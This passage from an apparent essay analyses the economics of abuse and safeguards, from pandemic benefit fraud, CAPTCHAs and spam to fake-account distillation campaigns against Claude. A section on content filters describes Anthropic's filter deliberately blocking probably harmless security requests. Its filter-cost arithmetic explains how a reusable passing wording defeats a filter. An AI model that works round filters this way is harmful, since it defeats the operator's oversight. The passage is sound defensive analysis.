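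Other official figures measure different things. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Unemployment Insurance*, estimated more than $60 billion in fraud by applying the regular programme's lower-bound fraud rate to pandemic spending. AEI's *Up to $135 Billion in Pandemic Unemployment Fraud and Still Counting* attributes much of the later increase to including Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. The Labor Department's inspector general estimated at least $191 billion in improper payments, but these include overpayments that involved no fraud, as the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Fraud* explains.

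Reports to the Federal Trade Commission of identity theft involving government documents or benefits increased by 2,920 percent from 2019 to 2020, or about thirtyfold. A $600 supplement would have raised the weekly payoff thirtyfold only if the ordinary benefit had been about $20, and it was far higher. The increase in reports was so far out of proportion to the increase in the payoff that this almost certainly counts as an abrupt failure, even though reports aren't the same as successful thefts.

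It is harder to tell how much of it came from the larger payments and how much from the weaker checks. Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market*, offer the best evidence on the checks. Using records of 35 million transactions, they took 84,310 cards that had received benefits and used an algorithm to group them by how money came in and went out. They labelled a card suspicious if it received unusually large benefits and its holder withdrew an unusually large share in cash. Then they compared states before and after those states introduced identity verification, which typically required a photo of the applicant and of an identity document.

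Verification cut benefits paid to suspicious cards by 27 percent over six months, and by as much as 40 percent in the later months. Payments to ordinary cards didn't fall significantly. A smaller payoff can't explain the result, because the states hadn't made benefits less generous at the same time. A national trend can't explain it either, because the comparison removes changes that affected all states in the same month. For the same reason, the study can't measure the effect of the $600 supplement. The suspicious group may have included some honest claimants, and verification could stop only people using somebody else's identity, so the 27 percent figure probably doesn't capture everything that better checks could have prevented.

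A comparison between programmes also suggests that checks mattered. *Anomalous Unemployment Insurance Payments During the Pandemic* (Kuka, 2025) used tax records to identify payments that looked improper. They made up 45 percent of payments under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which relied on self-certification. Subtracting that programme from the totals gives a rate of about 15 percent elsewhere. Claimants in both groups could get the federal supplement, so it can't account for the gap. But some of the gap may arise because gig workers' earnings are hard to verify even when their claims are honest. *Social Insurance with Imperfect Eligibility Screening* (Isen, Kuka and Stuart, 2026) compared areas on either side of state borders and found that state policies explained part of the geographical variation.

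Higher payments would probably have drawn more fraud even if the checks had not been weakened, though less than the states suffered. They also made each fraudulent claim that got past the weaker checks worth more, so the two changes may well have multiplied each other's effects. The size of each effect is unknown.

The states' experience resembles enforcement swamping, except that most of the people who overloaded the system were honest. If investigators can't tell a fraudulent claim from a real one without checking it, a fifteenfold rise in claims cuts each fraud's chance of being checked to a fifteenth of what it was, even before anyone reassigns the investigators. Later enforcement made up for little of this. By spring 2023 states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments, about a twentieth of GAO's lower estimate, and had recovered $1.2 billion. It is less certain that one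 fraud then encouraged the next. Khetan and colleagues cite research that found fraud in pandemic programmes spreading through social networks, as the theory predicts, but the immediate effect of identity verification suggests that the surge wasn't self-sustaining.

### Bug bounties and cheap reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find security flaws in software. It protects a project by giving people a lawful way to earn money from a flaw, but somebody has to read every report. AI models have made plausible reports very easy to write.

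The clearest example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's submissions appeared to be worthless AI-written text, and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Three or four of the security team's seven members typically had to look at each report. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports.

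Even a bad report can be worth sending. If a valid report earns $500 and a careless one has a 1 percent chance of being accepted, the careless one is worth $5 on average. Someone who needs an afternoon to write it won't bother, but someone who can generate it for a few cents will, and may send dozens. A fall in the cost of writing can therefore cause a flood of reports even if the reward stays the same. At curl, cheaper writing seems more likely to have caused the flood than a larger reward, although the reward still gave people a reason to write. The project couldn't make AI models more expensive, so it removed the reward.

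Here the overload doesn't make itself worse the way it does with Kleiman's commuters. A sender who faces no penalty gains nothing when others also send bad reports, unless tired reviewers start accepting them. The overload harms the reviewers and the honest researchers who lose their reward or wait longer for an answer.

### Why most weak safeguards are left alone

Florêncio and Herley argue, in the work on pets' names and elsewhere, that most weak safeguards survive because breaking them would earn an attacker too little. The internet had about two billion users when Herley wrote in 2014. Even if two million people had been attacking them, each attacker would have had 1,000 users to deal with. Most people who ignored security advice escaped regular harm because nobody attacked them in particular.

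The sums were also modest. Herley cites estimates of $97 million a year for fake antivirus software worldwide and $10 million for the scam in which a supposedly stranded traveller asks friends for money. Stolen bank credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Buyers would surely have paid more if they could reliably empty the accounts.

The price is low because access is hard to turn into cash. Suppose a thief has 10,000 bank passwords and 50 go-betweens, each of whom can move money twice. The thief can rob 100 accounts, and stealing another 10,000 passwords wouldn't raise that number. The password system could then fail completely and losses would hardly change, because the number of go-betweens limits how many accounts the thief can rob.

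Good targets are already hard to recognise, and they get much harder to find as they become rarer. In Herley's example, clues that are right 90 percent of the time when one person in 100 is worth attacking are right less than 0.1 percent of the time when one person in 100,000 is. An attacker who moves on from the obvious victims therefore soon fails many more times for each success, which slows the spread of any attack that takes work for each victim.

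A low payoff doesn't deter attackers who aren't after money. Herley mentions the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and wiped several of his devices, though they could probably have made very little money from it.

These brakes also depend on conditions that can change. During the pandemic, state agencies would put benefits on a debit card and mail it to any address the claimant chose. A thief could then withdraw the money from a cash machine, without recruiting anyone to make an irreversible transfer. In the fastest of Khetan and colleagues' suspicious groups, cardholders withdrew cash an average of 14 hours after a payment arrived. Some of the weakness in the checks predated the pandemic. Kuka found that states with more fraud before the pandemic tended to have more anomalous payments during it. A safeguard may look sound for years only because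 attackers can't cash out, then fail quickly once cashing out becomes easy.

### Cutting off the payments

Defenders can also make cashing out harder. *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Kirill Levchenko and colleagues, traced how spam advertising made money, from the message to the delivery of the goods. The researchers collected three months of spam, mapped the websites behind it and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the money. A few banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software.

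This made the banks a much better target than the websites. A spammer can cheaply replace a blocked web address, but a merchant who loses a bank has to find another that will accept card payments for a dubious business. Far fewer banks than web hosts will serve such a business. The spam can keep arriving at the same rate, but it earns nothing if customers can't pay.

*Priceless* (2012), a follow-up by Damon McCoy and colleagues, covers two years of such payments for counterfeit medicines and software. Brand owners made test purchases, identified the merchant's bank and complained to the card networks, which could press the bank to drop the merchant. Persistent complaints disrupted the trade, and some sellers could no longer take cards. Isolated complaints did less, because a seller with a second bank could switch. Sellers also began to vet customers more closely to keep out test buyers, which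 risked turning away real buyers.

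## Rate limits and tests meant to keep out machines

Blocking a spammer's payments lowers what an attack earns. A rate limit works on the other side of the break-even condition and raises what each action costs. Suppose that a messaging service lets each account send 100 messages before it demands more proof of identity, and that a fake account costs $3. A spammer who uses up accounts in this way pays 3 cents a message. In general, if an identity costs c and lasts for one quota of r actions, each action costs

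c ÷ r

A rate limit keeps out only those uses that earn less than the cost of buying extra accounts to get around it. If a message earns 4 cents, the spammer makes a dollar on every account and will want as many as sellers can supply, though shortages or higher prices may slow the buying.

Many limits renew. If an account can send 100 messages a day and survives for ten days, the attacker's cost falls to 0.3 cents a message. Closing bad accounts after one day instead of ten raises that cost as much as cutting the limit to ten messages a day would, and honest customers can still send 100.

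The limit has to be high enough for honest people to use the platform normally and low enough to keep c ÷ r above what an attacker earns per action, and there may be no limit that meets both conditions.

### Many identities with one owner

A rate limit applies to each identity, and one person may have thousands. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines whether a system can prevent this when its computers know one another only through the messages they exchange and no authority can say which of them are distinct. Two identities can then prove that they belong to different computers only by doing something one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

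If admission requires solving a computational puzzle, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. Making the puzzles harder doesn't help, because the weakest honest participants have to solve them too. The limit of ten holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve one puzzle, gain admission, and use the same computer to solve the next, as many times as they like.

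The second result applies to online services because they sign up customers one at a time. Each new identity costs the attacker something, but the attacker can keep paying for more, so the limit the operator intended for each person in practice depends on how much that person spends.

Existing members can't reliably vouch for new ones either. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, anyone who controls three accounts can admit any number of others. AI agents that rate one another's work have the same problem.

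The remaining option is an authority that ties each identity to one party. Many systems rely on such an authority implicitly. A service that counts by network address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and one that counts by phone number relies on phone companies. Douceur warns that an apparently unrelated change to the mechanism can undermine the security of every system that relies on it. His example is a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which would have removed much of the central control that one file-storage system depended on.

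### Postage for email

The most thorough attempt to make each action take effort concerned email. *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that anyone who wants to use a shared resource should first have to compute something moderately hard. A sender's computer would solve a puzzle for each email. In hashcash, the best-known version, the computer keeps changing a number attached to the message until a hash function scrambles the two into a string that starts with enough zeros. This takes many tries, but the recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. Someone who sends a few messages a day would hardly notice the work, while a spammer who sends millions would need many computers.

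Making a computer solve a puzzle before it sends each email deters spammers only if the puzzle takes long enough. *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, by Laurie and Clayton, calculates the time needed; a version revised in September 2004 corrects an arithmetical error. A computer for sending spam cost about $1 a day, half for the machine and half for electricity and the connection. Spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents a message, so each computer had to send 20,000 messages a day to cover its cost. A puzzle that takes 4.3 seconds would limit a computer to about that number and remove the profit.

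But postage would probably raise the price of spam. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents a message, and advertisers could afford to pay that again. About three messages in 100,000 led to a sale, so at 0.1 cents a message an advertiser would pay $33 for each sale. A mortgage lead was worth $50 and a mobile phone sale about $85. Laurie and Clayton calculated that the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to stop spam at that price.

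Many spammers already sent their messages through other people's infected machines, which cost them very little. For them, the puzzle adds little expense and only limits how many messages a given number of machines can send. If spammers control a million machines and the aim is to keep spam to 1 percent of legitimate email, the puzzle must limit each machine to 250 messages a day.

| Situation | Messages per machine per day | Time per puzzle |
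|---|---|---|
| Spam sells for 0.005 cents a message | 20,000 | 4.3 seconds |
| Spam sells for 0.1 cents a message | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| Spammers use a million hijacked machines | 250 | 346 seconds |

The first two rows rest on slightly different assumptions. In the first, the spammer only needs to cover the cost of the computer, while in the second the spammer also wants to earn $1 a day from each one. At 0.1 cents a message, a spammer could cover costs with 1,000 messages a day, and stopping that would take a puzzle of about 86 seconds. So a 43-second puzzle is, if anything, too easy.

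An average honest machine sent about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists. A limit of 2,000 a day would leave honest senders less room than it seems to, because spammers would buy fast computers while honest people used the ones they had. Even with puzzles designed to narrow the gap, the slowest machines took four times as long as the fastest, which cut the honest sender's limit to about eight times the average. If spammers used hijacked machines, the limit would be about four times the average. A stricter aim of one spam in every thousand messages would allow each machine only 25 messages a day, less than half the honest average.

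Laurie and Clayton then checked these limits against one weekday's email records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. That day, 93.5 percent of the customers sent fewer than 60 messages. The looser limit would have blocked 0.62 percent of customers and the stricter one 1.56 percent. But many people turned on their computers only shortly before sending mail, so they could not solve puzzles all day and night as a spammer's machines could. Applied by the hour, the looser limit would have affected 5 percent of customers and the stricter one 13 percent.

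These figures come from one provider on one day, and the spam prices are rough. But Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders needed and what spammers could do, and they found a factor of only four or eight. Better data would be unlikely to make up that shortfall. They concluded that requiring the same puzzle for every message could not work.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, replied that the puzzle need not be the same for everyone. They used the first version's slightly different figures, but their main idea doesn't depend on them. A trusted sender solves a 10-second puzzle for each message. When a filter detects a spam message, the sender must solve a 350-second puzzle for each of the next 14 messages. New senders also start with the longer puzzle, so a spammer can't escape the penalty by taking a new identity.

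One simulation tested a scheme that requires computing time for each message, and more of it from senders whose earlier messages were flagged as spam. The filter recognised 99 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest messages. Spammers needed an average of 349 seconds of computing per message, and honest senders needed 52. About one honest message in eight was sent at the higher rate because of an earlier false alarm. Someone who sent 480 messages a day, eight times the average, would need about seven hours of computing, which is burdensome but possible.

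The filter doesn't have to be very good. With slightly different settings and a filter that caught only 60 percent of spam, spammers still had to compute for 348 seconds per message, because only about one spam message in sixteen got the easy puzzle. But honest newcomers also have to compute for about 82 minutes before anyone trusts them. Liu and Camp justify making the first puzzles so hard by citing an industry estimate that more than 95 percent of mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious.

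This seems a good answer to the objection that no single puzzle difficulty suits everyone, but it does less to show that puzzles would have ended spam. Liu and Camp acknowledge that their model assumes everybody adopts the system at once, which almost never happens. The scheme also needs a filter and a record of each sender's behaviour, and a mail service that has both can already block most spam without puzzles.

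### CAPTCHAs and the people who solve them

A CAPTCHA is a test that people should find easy and machines hard, such as reading distorted letters. Websites use it so that every new account requires some human attention. An attacker who can hire people to solve the tests can meet this requirement cheaply, and a market for this labour developed quickly.

For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight CAPTCHA-solving services and registered as workers with two suppliers of labour. At most of the services, 86 to 89 percent of answers were correct, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Workers could earn as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2007, but typical offers fell to $1.50 by mid-2008 and $1 by mid-2009, and $0.75 was common in 2010. By then customers paid as little as $1 per thousand. Anyone with an internet connection could do the work, so it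 moved from Eastern Europe to countries with lower wages, such as Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam.

The fall in the price of solving CAPTCHAs lowered c, though websites had done nothing to cause it. Motoyama and colleagues consider a free email account used to send spam. They estimate that spam for medicines earns about a thousandth of a cent per message, a rough figure from one study of messages sent by another route. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, an account pays for its CAPTCHA after about 100 messages. At $10, it would have taken 1,000. If a mail service closed spam accounts after 500 messages, a spammer would not have recovered the cost of the CAPTCHA at the old price but would at the new one, even though the CAPTCHA was as hard for machines as before.

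At the time, programs that solved CAPTCHAs were less of a threat than people hired to solve them. Suppose that a program costs $10,000 to write and gets 30 percent of answers right, while workers charge 50 cents per thousand correct answers. The program becomes cheaper only after 20 million correct answers, which take more than 65 million attempts. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the whole industry could solve about a million CAPTCHAs a day, so solving 20 million of a single type would take nearly three weeks of its entire output.

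A website can usually change its puzzle before then. One program for solving CAPTCHAs became public in December 2009, and the service it targeted had changed its images by late January. Sites could also recognise a program by its many wrong answers. The owner of one solving service, who had tried software, told the researchers it was "a big waste of time". Changing the puzzle easily stops a program that could otherwise be reused, but it does little about hired workers, who can usually learn to solve the new one.

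The price of solving CAPTCHAs fell about tenfold in three years, but Motoyama and colleagues did not measure how much abuse rose as a result, so none of this shows that CAPTCHAs failed abruptly. They describe CAPTCHAs as reducing every attacker's profit, but by less over time. A site with little to steal may need no other defence. Other sites need a second one, such as text-message verification or quickly shutting down abusive accounts, but it only has to take effect before an account earns back what the attacker spent on it. Using it on everyone from the start would cost more and annoy honest users.

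Software eventually beat distorted text. In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues attribute the decline of text CAPTCHAs to machine-learning attacks, and cite a 2023 study in which fewer than 12 percent of leading websites with CAPTCHAs still used text. Most had changed to tests that also track how visitors behave on the page, such as how they move the mouse. The solving services adapted to these too. When Nguyen and colleagues wrote, more than a decade after the 2010 study, the services charged $1 to $4 per thousand, about the same as before.

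The same researchers recorded 425,257 attempts on 1,417 sites over 92 days. About 60 percent targeted Twitter, mostly to open automated accounts. Other customers wanted concert tickets or visa appointments, which can be worth many dollars each, so a test that costs at most 0.4 cents to pass does little by itself to deter them.

With AI models that can interpret images without special training, attackers don't have to spend $10,000 on a new program whenever a site changes its puzzle, so quick changes protect the site less. The models still have to cost less than hired workers, however. If workers charge $1 per thousand correct answers, a model that is right half the time has to cost less than 50 cents per thousand attempts. It is unclear how far AI has lowered the market price. AI may have a larger effect on how many puzzles a service can solve, because the service can run more copies of a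 program much faster than it can recruit workers.

### Phone numbers as a more expensive identity

If attackers can get a website's CAPTCHAs solved too cheaply, the site can ask for something that costs them more, such as a phone number. By 2010 Google was sending text messages to check some new accounts, typically when many were created from the same place. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for about $8 per thousand, had become hard to find at any price.

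By 2014 merchants were selling phone-verified Google accounts again. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, bought 2,217 of them from seven merchants, at $85 to $500 per thousand. Some other email providers' accounts cost $5 to $8 per thousand. At the spam revenue Motoyama and colleagues assumed, even the cheapest verified Google account would have to send 8,500 messages to pay for itself, compared with 100 for an account that required only a CAPTCHA. Google disabled 68 percent of the purchased accounts within a month, so many would have had little time to send that many.

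The price of verified accounts then fell by 30 to 40 percent. Google had relied on phone companies to make numbers scarce, but free internet phone services were giving them away, the kind of change Douceur had warned about. One method of using these services, which no longer works, accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January. Internet phone numbers made up only 24 percent of the full sample of 300,000 disabled accounts, so use of that method must have been concentrated in those months. This fits a reusable way around phone verification that spread fast, although these percentages don't measure how much the total number of bad accounts grew.

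In January Google blocked some internet phone numbers and let others, along with numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies, verify only one account each. Account prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, the internet phone company that had supplied the numbers for 80 percent of the earlier accounts supplied them for only 12 percent. The merchants had found other sources of numbers, which were apparently more expensive.

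Google couldn't block every phone company that fake accounts used without also blocking many legitimate users. Of the eight most abused companies, one internet phone company had mostly bad registrations, but at least 91 percent of registrations at each of the other seven were good. The heavy email senders in Laurie and Clayton's records posed a similar problem. Limiting each phone number to one account makes it more expensive for merchants to register thousands of accounts, and it rarely inconveniences anyone who needs only one.

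The recovery of the price is the best evidence in this case that the response worked, because the price is what an attacker has to pay. Researchers now track the prices of fake accounts daily. But sellers kept looking for cheap phone numbers. By 2022, according to Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones Reveals Flaws*, services offered numbers from many countries for one-time use. Some of these services relied on infected phones, so someone else had paid for the numbers, as with the hijacked computers that sent spam.

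### Mass accounts for copying AI models

Account limits have recently had to protect the abilities of AI models, which are far more valuable than an inbox. In distillation, developers train a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities that took someone else years to develop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese competitor that wants Claude's answers has to get them through somebody else's account or a fraudulent one.

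Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three such campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Together they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

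Larger cases followed. In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (台灣產經新聞網, Taiwan, *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊*, 2026). That is about 26 exchanges per account per day. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later count of 151 million exchanges from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. The two counts overlap in time and may define accounts differently, but there is no sign in either that per-account limits held back the total very much.

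The accusations come from a competitor of the accused. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common technique and says the allegations are meant to hold back China's progress. Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment. But the fact that distillation is common doesn't explain the fake accounts. In September, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

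The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. That claim is harder to establish than the existence of the campaigns, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.

The highest price Thomas and colleagues found in 2014 was 50 cents per account. At that price, 24,000 accounts would cost $12,000. Accounts with access to a leading AI model surely cost more, and the user also has to pay for the computing or find someone else to pay. But even at $50 each, the accounts would cost $1.2 million. DeepSeek publicly put the cost of training one of its models at $5.6 million, which the agencies consider misleadingly low because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. If copied answers save a company even part of such a sum,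 or several months of work, no plausible price for an account will deter it.

A lower limit wouldn't help much either. Programmers and businesses may send an AI model hundreds of requests a day, so a limit low enough to make copying unprofitable would probably block these legitimate users first. With 25,000 accounts, a cap of 26 exchanges per account per day would still have allowed the whole campaign that Anthropic described in June.

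These reports show that the limits failed, but they are poor evidence of how suddenly they failed. Although the totals grew during 2026, Anthropic was also improving its detection, and nobody has published a count of such accounts over time. The reports do show how fast an established attacker can switch to a more valuable target. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax didn't have to wait for a supplier because it already had the accounts.

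Anthropic's response relies more on finding accounts that act together than on counting what each account does. A request that seems ordinary by itself stands out when tens of thousands of similar ones arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic has also tightened checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters used most often, such as education and research accounts. It shares its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers, which matters because a campaign spread over several companies can look small to each of them.

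The agencies also recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. This lowers the payoff from copying, so it can work even if accounts stay cheap. But companies have to identify the copiers correctly, and the agencies report that some campaigns already check answer quality for signs of such countermeasures. An honest customer mistaken for a copier would get worse answers and might never learn why.

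## Content filters

Content filters block some honest people as attackers because they work from probabilities. A filter scores each message, advertisement or request by how much it resembles known abuse. A simple filter adds points for features such as a suspicious link, while a classifier calculates the score from patterns in past examples. The filter blocks every item that scores above the operator's chosen threshold.

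Honest and harmful items often look alike. A pharmacy's email to a customer may name the same medicine as a spam email. If the operator lowers the threshold score for blocking an item, the filter stops more abuse but also more honest items. The figures below are for an imaginary filter and an attacker who pays a hundredth of a cent per try.

| Threshold | Harmful items that pass | Honest items blocked | Attacker's cost per delivery |
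|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 0.01% | $0.001 |
| Medium | 1% | 0.5% | $0.01 |
| Strict | 0.1% | 10% | $0.10 |

The last column comes from a simple division:

cost per delivered item = cost per try ÷ chance of passing

Under the strict setting, the attacker needs 1,000 tries at $0.0001 each, or $0.10, for one delivery. This restates the block rate required by the break-even condition as a price. Email postage would have charged every sender, whereas a filter raises costs mainly for the attacker. But the strict setting also blocks a tenth of honest senders' messages.

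The attacker pays that price only if every delivery takes a fresh search. Often a wording that gets through once will get through again, which makes it a reusable break. The cost of finding it is then spread over all its uses:

cost per delivered item = cost per try ÷ chance of passing ÷ number of uses

If an attacker uses a wording that passes the filter 1,000 times, the $0.10 cost of finding it falls to $0.0001 per use. Sending each copy costs another $0.0001, for a total of about $0.0002. An attack that earns $0.01 per delivery would lose $0.09 each time without reuse, but with reuse it makes a profit of almost $0.01. The filter still stops 99.9 percent of new wordings, so an operator who tests it only on those would see nothing wrong.

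If the operator blocks the wording after ten uses instead of 1,000, the cost rises back to about a cent and the attack stops paying. An operator that reacts quickly can therefore use a somewhat less strict filter, which usually inconveniences honest users less.

Some operators choose strict filters anyway. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin of its cybersecurity filter. The margin is the band of requests that the filter blocks because they don't look clearly safe, even though they are probably harmless. Some come from people trying to protect their own systems. Anthropic accepts these mistakes to be more confident that the filter will catch dangerous requests.

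### What a spam message earned

Spam offers the longest record of attackers working against filters, and *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured what spam earned. The researchers studied Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Its owners relayed orders to these computers through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of the intermediaries and changed the links in the orders so that the spam led to their own copy of the advertised pharmacy site. The copy showed an error page at checkout, so nobody paid, and the researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

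| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. That is close to the thousandth of a cent per message that Motoyama and colleagues assumed in their CAPTCHA work. With so few sales, chance alone could put the true value anywhere from about $5 to $11, and some of the payments might not have gone through. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns.

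Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost just under $80 per million messages, about ten times what the messages earned. Advertisers typically kept no more than half of that revenue and the pharmacy took the rest, so the safety margin, the ratio of cost to earnings, was about 20 for an advertiser who hired a sender. Yet the Storm botnet kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues infer that its owners ran the campaign themselves and paid only to develop and maintain the network. They estimate that the campaign brought in about $7,000 a day across all of Storm. The same filters could therefore make spam unprofitable for someone who hired a botnet but leave it profitable for the botnet's owner.

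### Why spam filters held

The researchers also had Storm send its spam to test accounts. About one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, about one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about one in 760.

At $80 per million messages, one delivery to a Gmail inbox cost $1.17. A visit to the pharmacy site was worth 26 cents on average, so the spammer would have lost money even if every recipient had clicked. At the university, a delivery cost about 6 cents, so nearly a quarter of recipients would have had to click for the spammer to break even.

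The sales probably came through mail services other than Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail. Those three had about a sixth of the addresses on Storm's lists, but at these rates only about 1,050 of the campaign's messages reached their inboxes. At least nine-tenths of the visits must have come from other services, unless people were clicking on messages in their spam folders. Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains that appeared to have no effective filtering, so Storm's operators seem to have made their money from weakly filtered services without defeating the better filters.

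A filter that checks only wording is fairly easy to get around. The Storm botnet, for example, automatically varied the text of every message. But a mail service can also score the sender. If a machine has sent spam before, its next message is suspect whatever it contains, and the spammer has to find another. Spammers could get hijacked machines cheaply, but each one soon stopped being useful.

Mail services also shared information about spam sources. One common blacklist collected the addresses of machines that had sent mail to spamtraps, which are mailboxes that exist only to attract spam. Of 40,864 Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on this list. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and the rest were listed after a median of 1.5 hours. If listing had taken a week, each machine could have sent about 112 times as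 much mail first, and the cost of replacing it would have fallen by the same factor per message.

After a machine was blacklisted, most mail domains accepted less of its spam. The blacklist may not be the only cause, because filters could also have learned to recognise the messages during the same hours. Either way, the spammer could make less use of the same machine or messages. A large mail service can also catch spam that a small one might miss, because a message that looks harmless in one mailbox is suspicious when it arrives in 10,000 at once.

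Spammers couldn't easily avoid detection by sending less. They earned $7.86 per million messages, so they needed enormous volume, which made them easier to detect. When filters improved, they moved to hijacked machines, varied their wording and sent still more. Email remained usable throughout, without the sudden collapse that unemployment insurance suffered in 2020. Later campaigns against the banks spammers used also reduced the payoff.

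The same filters offer less protection against an attacker who earns more per message. Someone who makes $2 on average from each message that reaches an inbox could pay Gmail's $1.17 and still profit. A fraudster who writes to one company's accounts department about a fake invoice may need to send only a few messages, which provide very little data for a shared blacklist.

### Scam advertisements

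Unlike a mail service, which earns nothing from the spam it delivers, an advertising platform makes money from fraudulent ads. In late 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters described internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems estimate at least a 95 percent chance that the advertiser is committing fraud.

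Some simple arithmetic shows when such a high threshold makes business sense. Let L be what the platform loses by banning an honest advertiser, and H what it loses by keeping a fraudster, after subtracting what the fraudster pays for ads. Banning is worthwhile when

probability of fraud > L ÷ (L + H)

If L is $19 and H is $1, the threshold is 95 percent. If the platform also had to repay $18 to the fraudster's victims, H would be $19 and the threshold would fall to 50 percent. If a fraudster pays the platform more for ads than they cost it, H is negative and the platform loses money by banning them, even when it is certain they are a fraudster. Nothing suggests that Meta used this formula, but it shows how Anderson's complaint about banks, that the people guarding a system aren't the ones who suffer when it fails, applies to a filter's threshold.

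Meta's staff estimated in late 2024 that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day and that the company earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is about 0.13 cents per showing, roughly 160 times what Storm's spam earned per message. The advertisers presumably earn more than this, or they would stop paying. Meta also projected that 10.1 percent of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

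Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view" and that the 10.1 percent estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025 and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

According to another document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could cost Meta no more than 0.15 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025, or about $135 million, including revenue lost from ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. If it did restrict the team, it was small compared with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk.

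Meta charges suspected fraudsters below the 95 percent threshold more to win its ad auctions, which raises the cost of each scam ad that people see, much as a better filter would. But a scammer who earns half a cent per showing can pay twice the usual 0.13 cents and still profit, while one who earns 0.15 cents cannot. The penalty therefore tends to leave the most profitable scams running, and Meta collects more from each of them. Stone said that in tests the penalty reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue.

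Banned ads made up about 19 percent of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers in 2024. A dedicated team cut this to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, which Stone said was always meant to be temporary, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent. The share rose quickly but less than doubled, so this was not an abrupt failure. Many of these advertisers were already profiting from scams, and weaker enforcement mostly let them resume.

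Taiwan's government changed the platform's incentives instead. It required Meta to verify every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there, and the company complied. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96 percent over about a year, although the government also took other measures. In its own tests in Taiwan and other places that required verification, Meta found that scam ads immediately dropped by up to 29 percent. Some of the blocked ads ran in other countries. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8 percent of its revenue.

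### Filters on AI models

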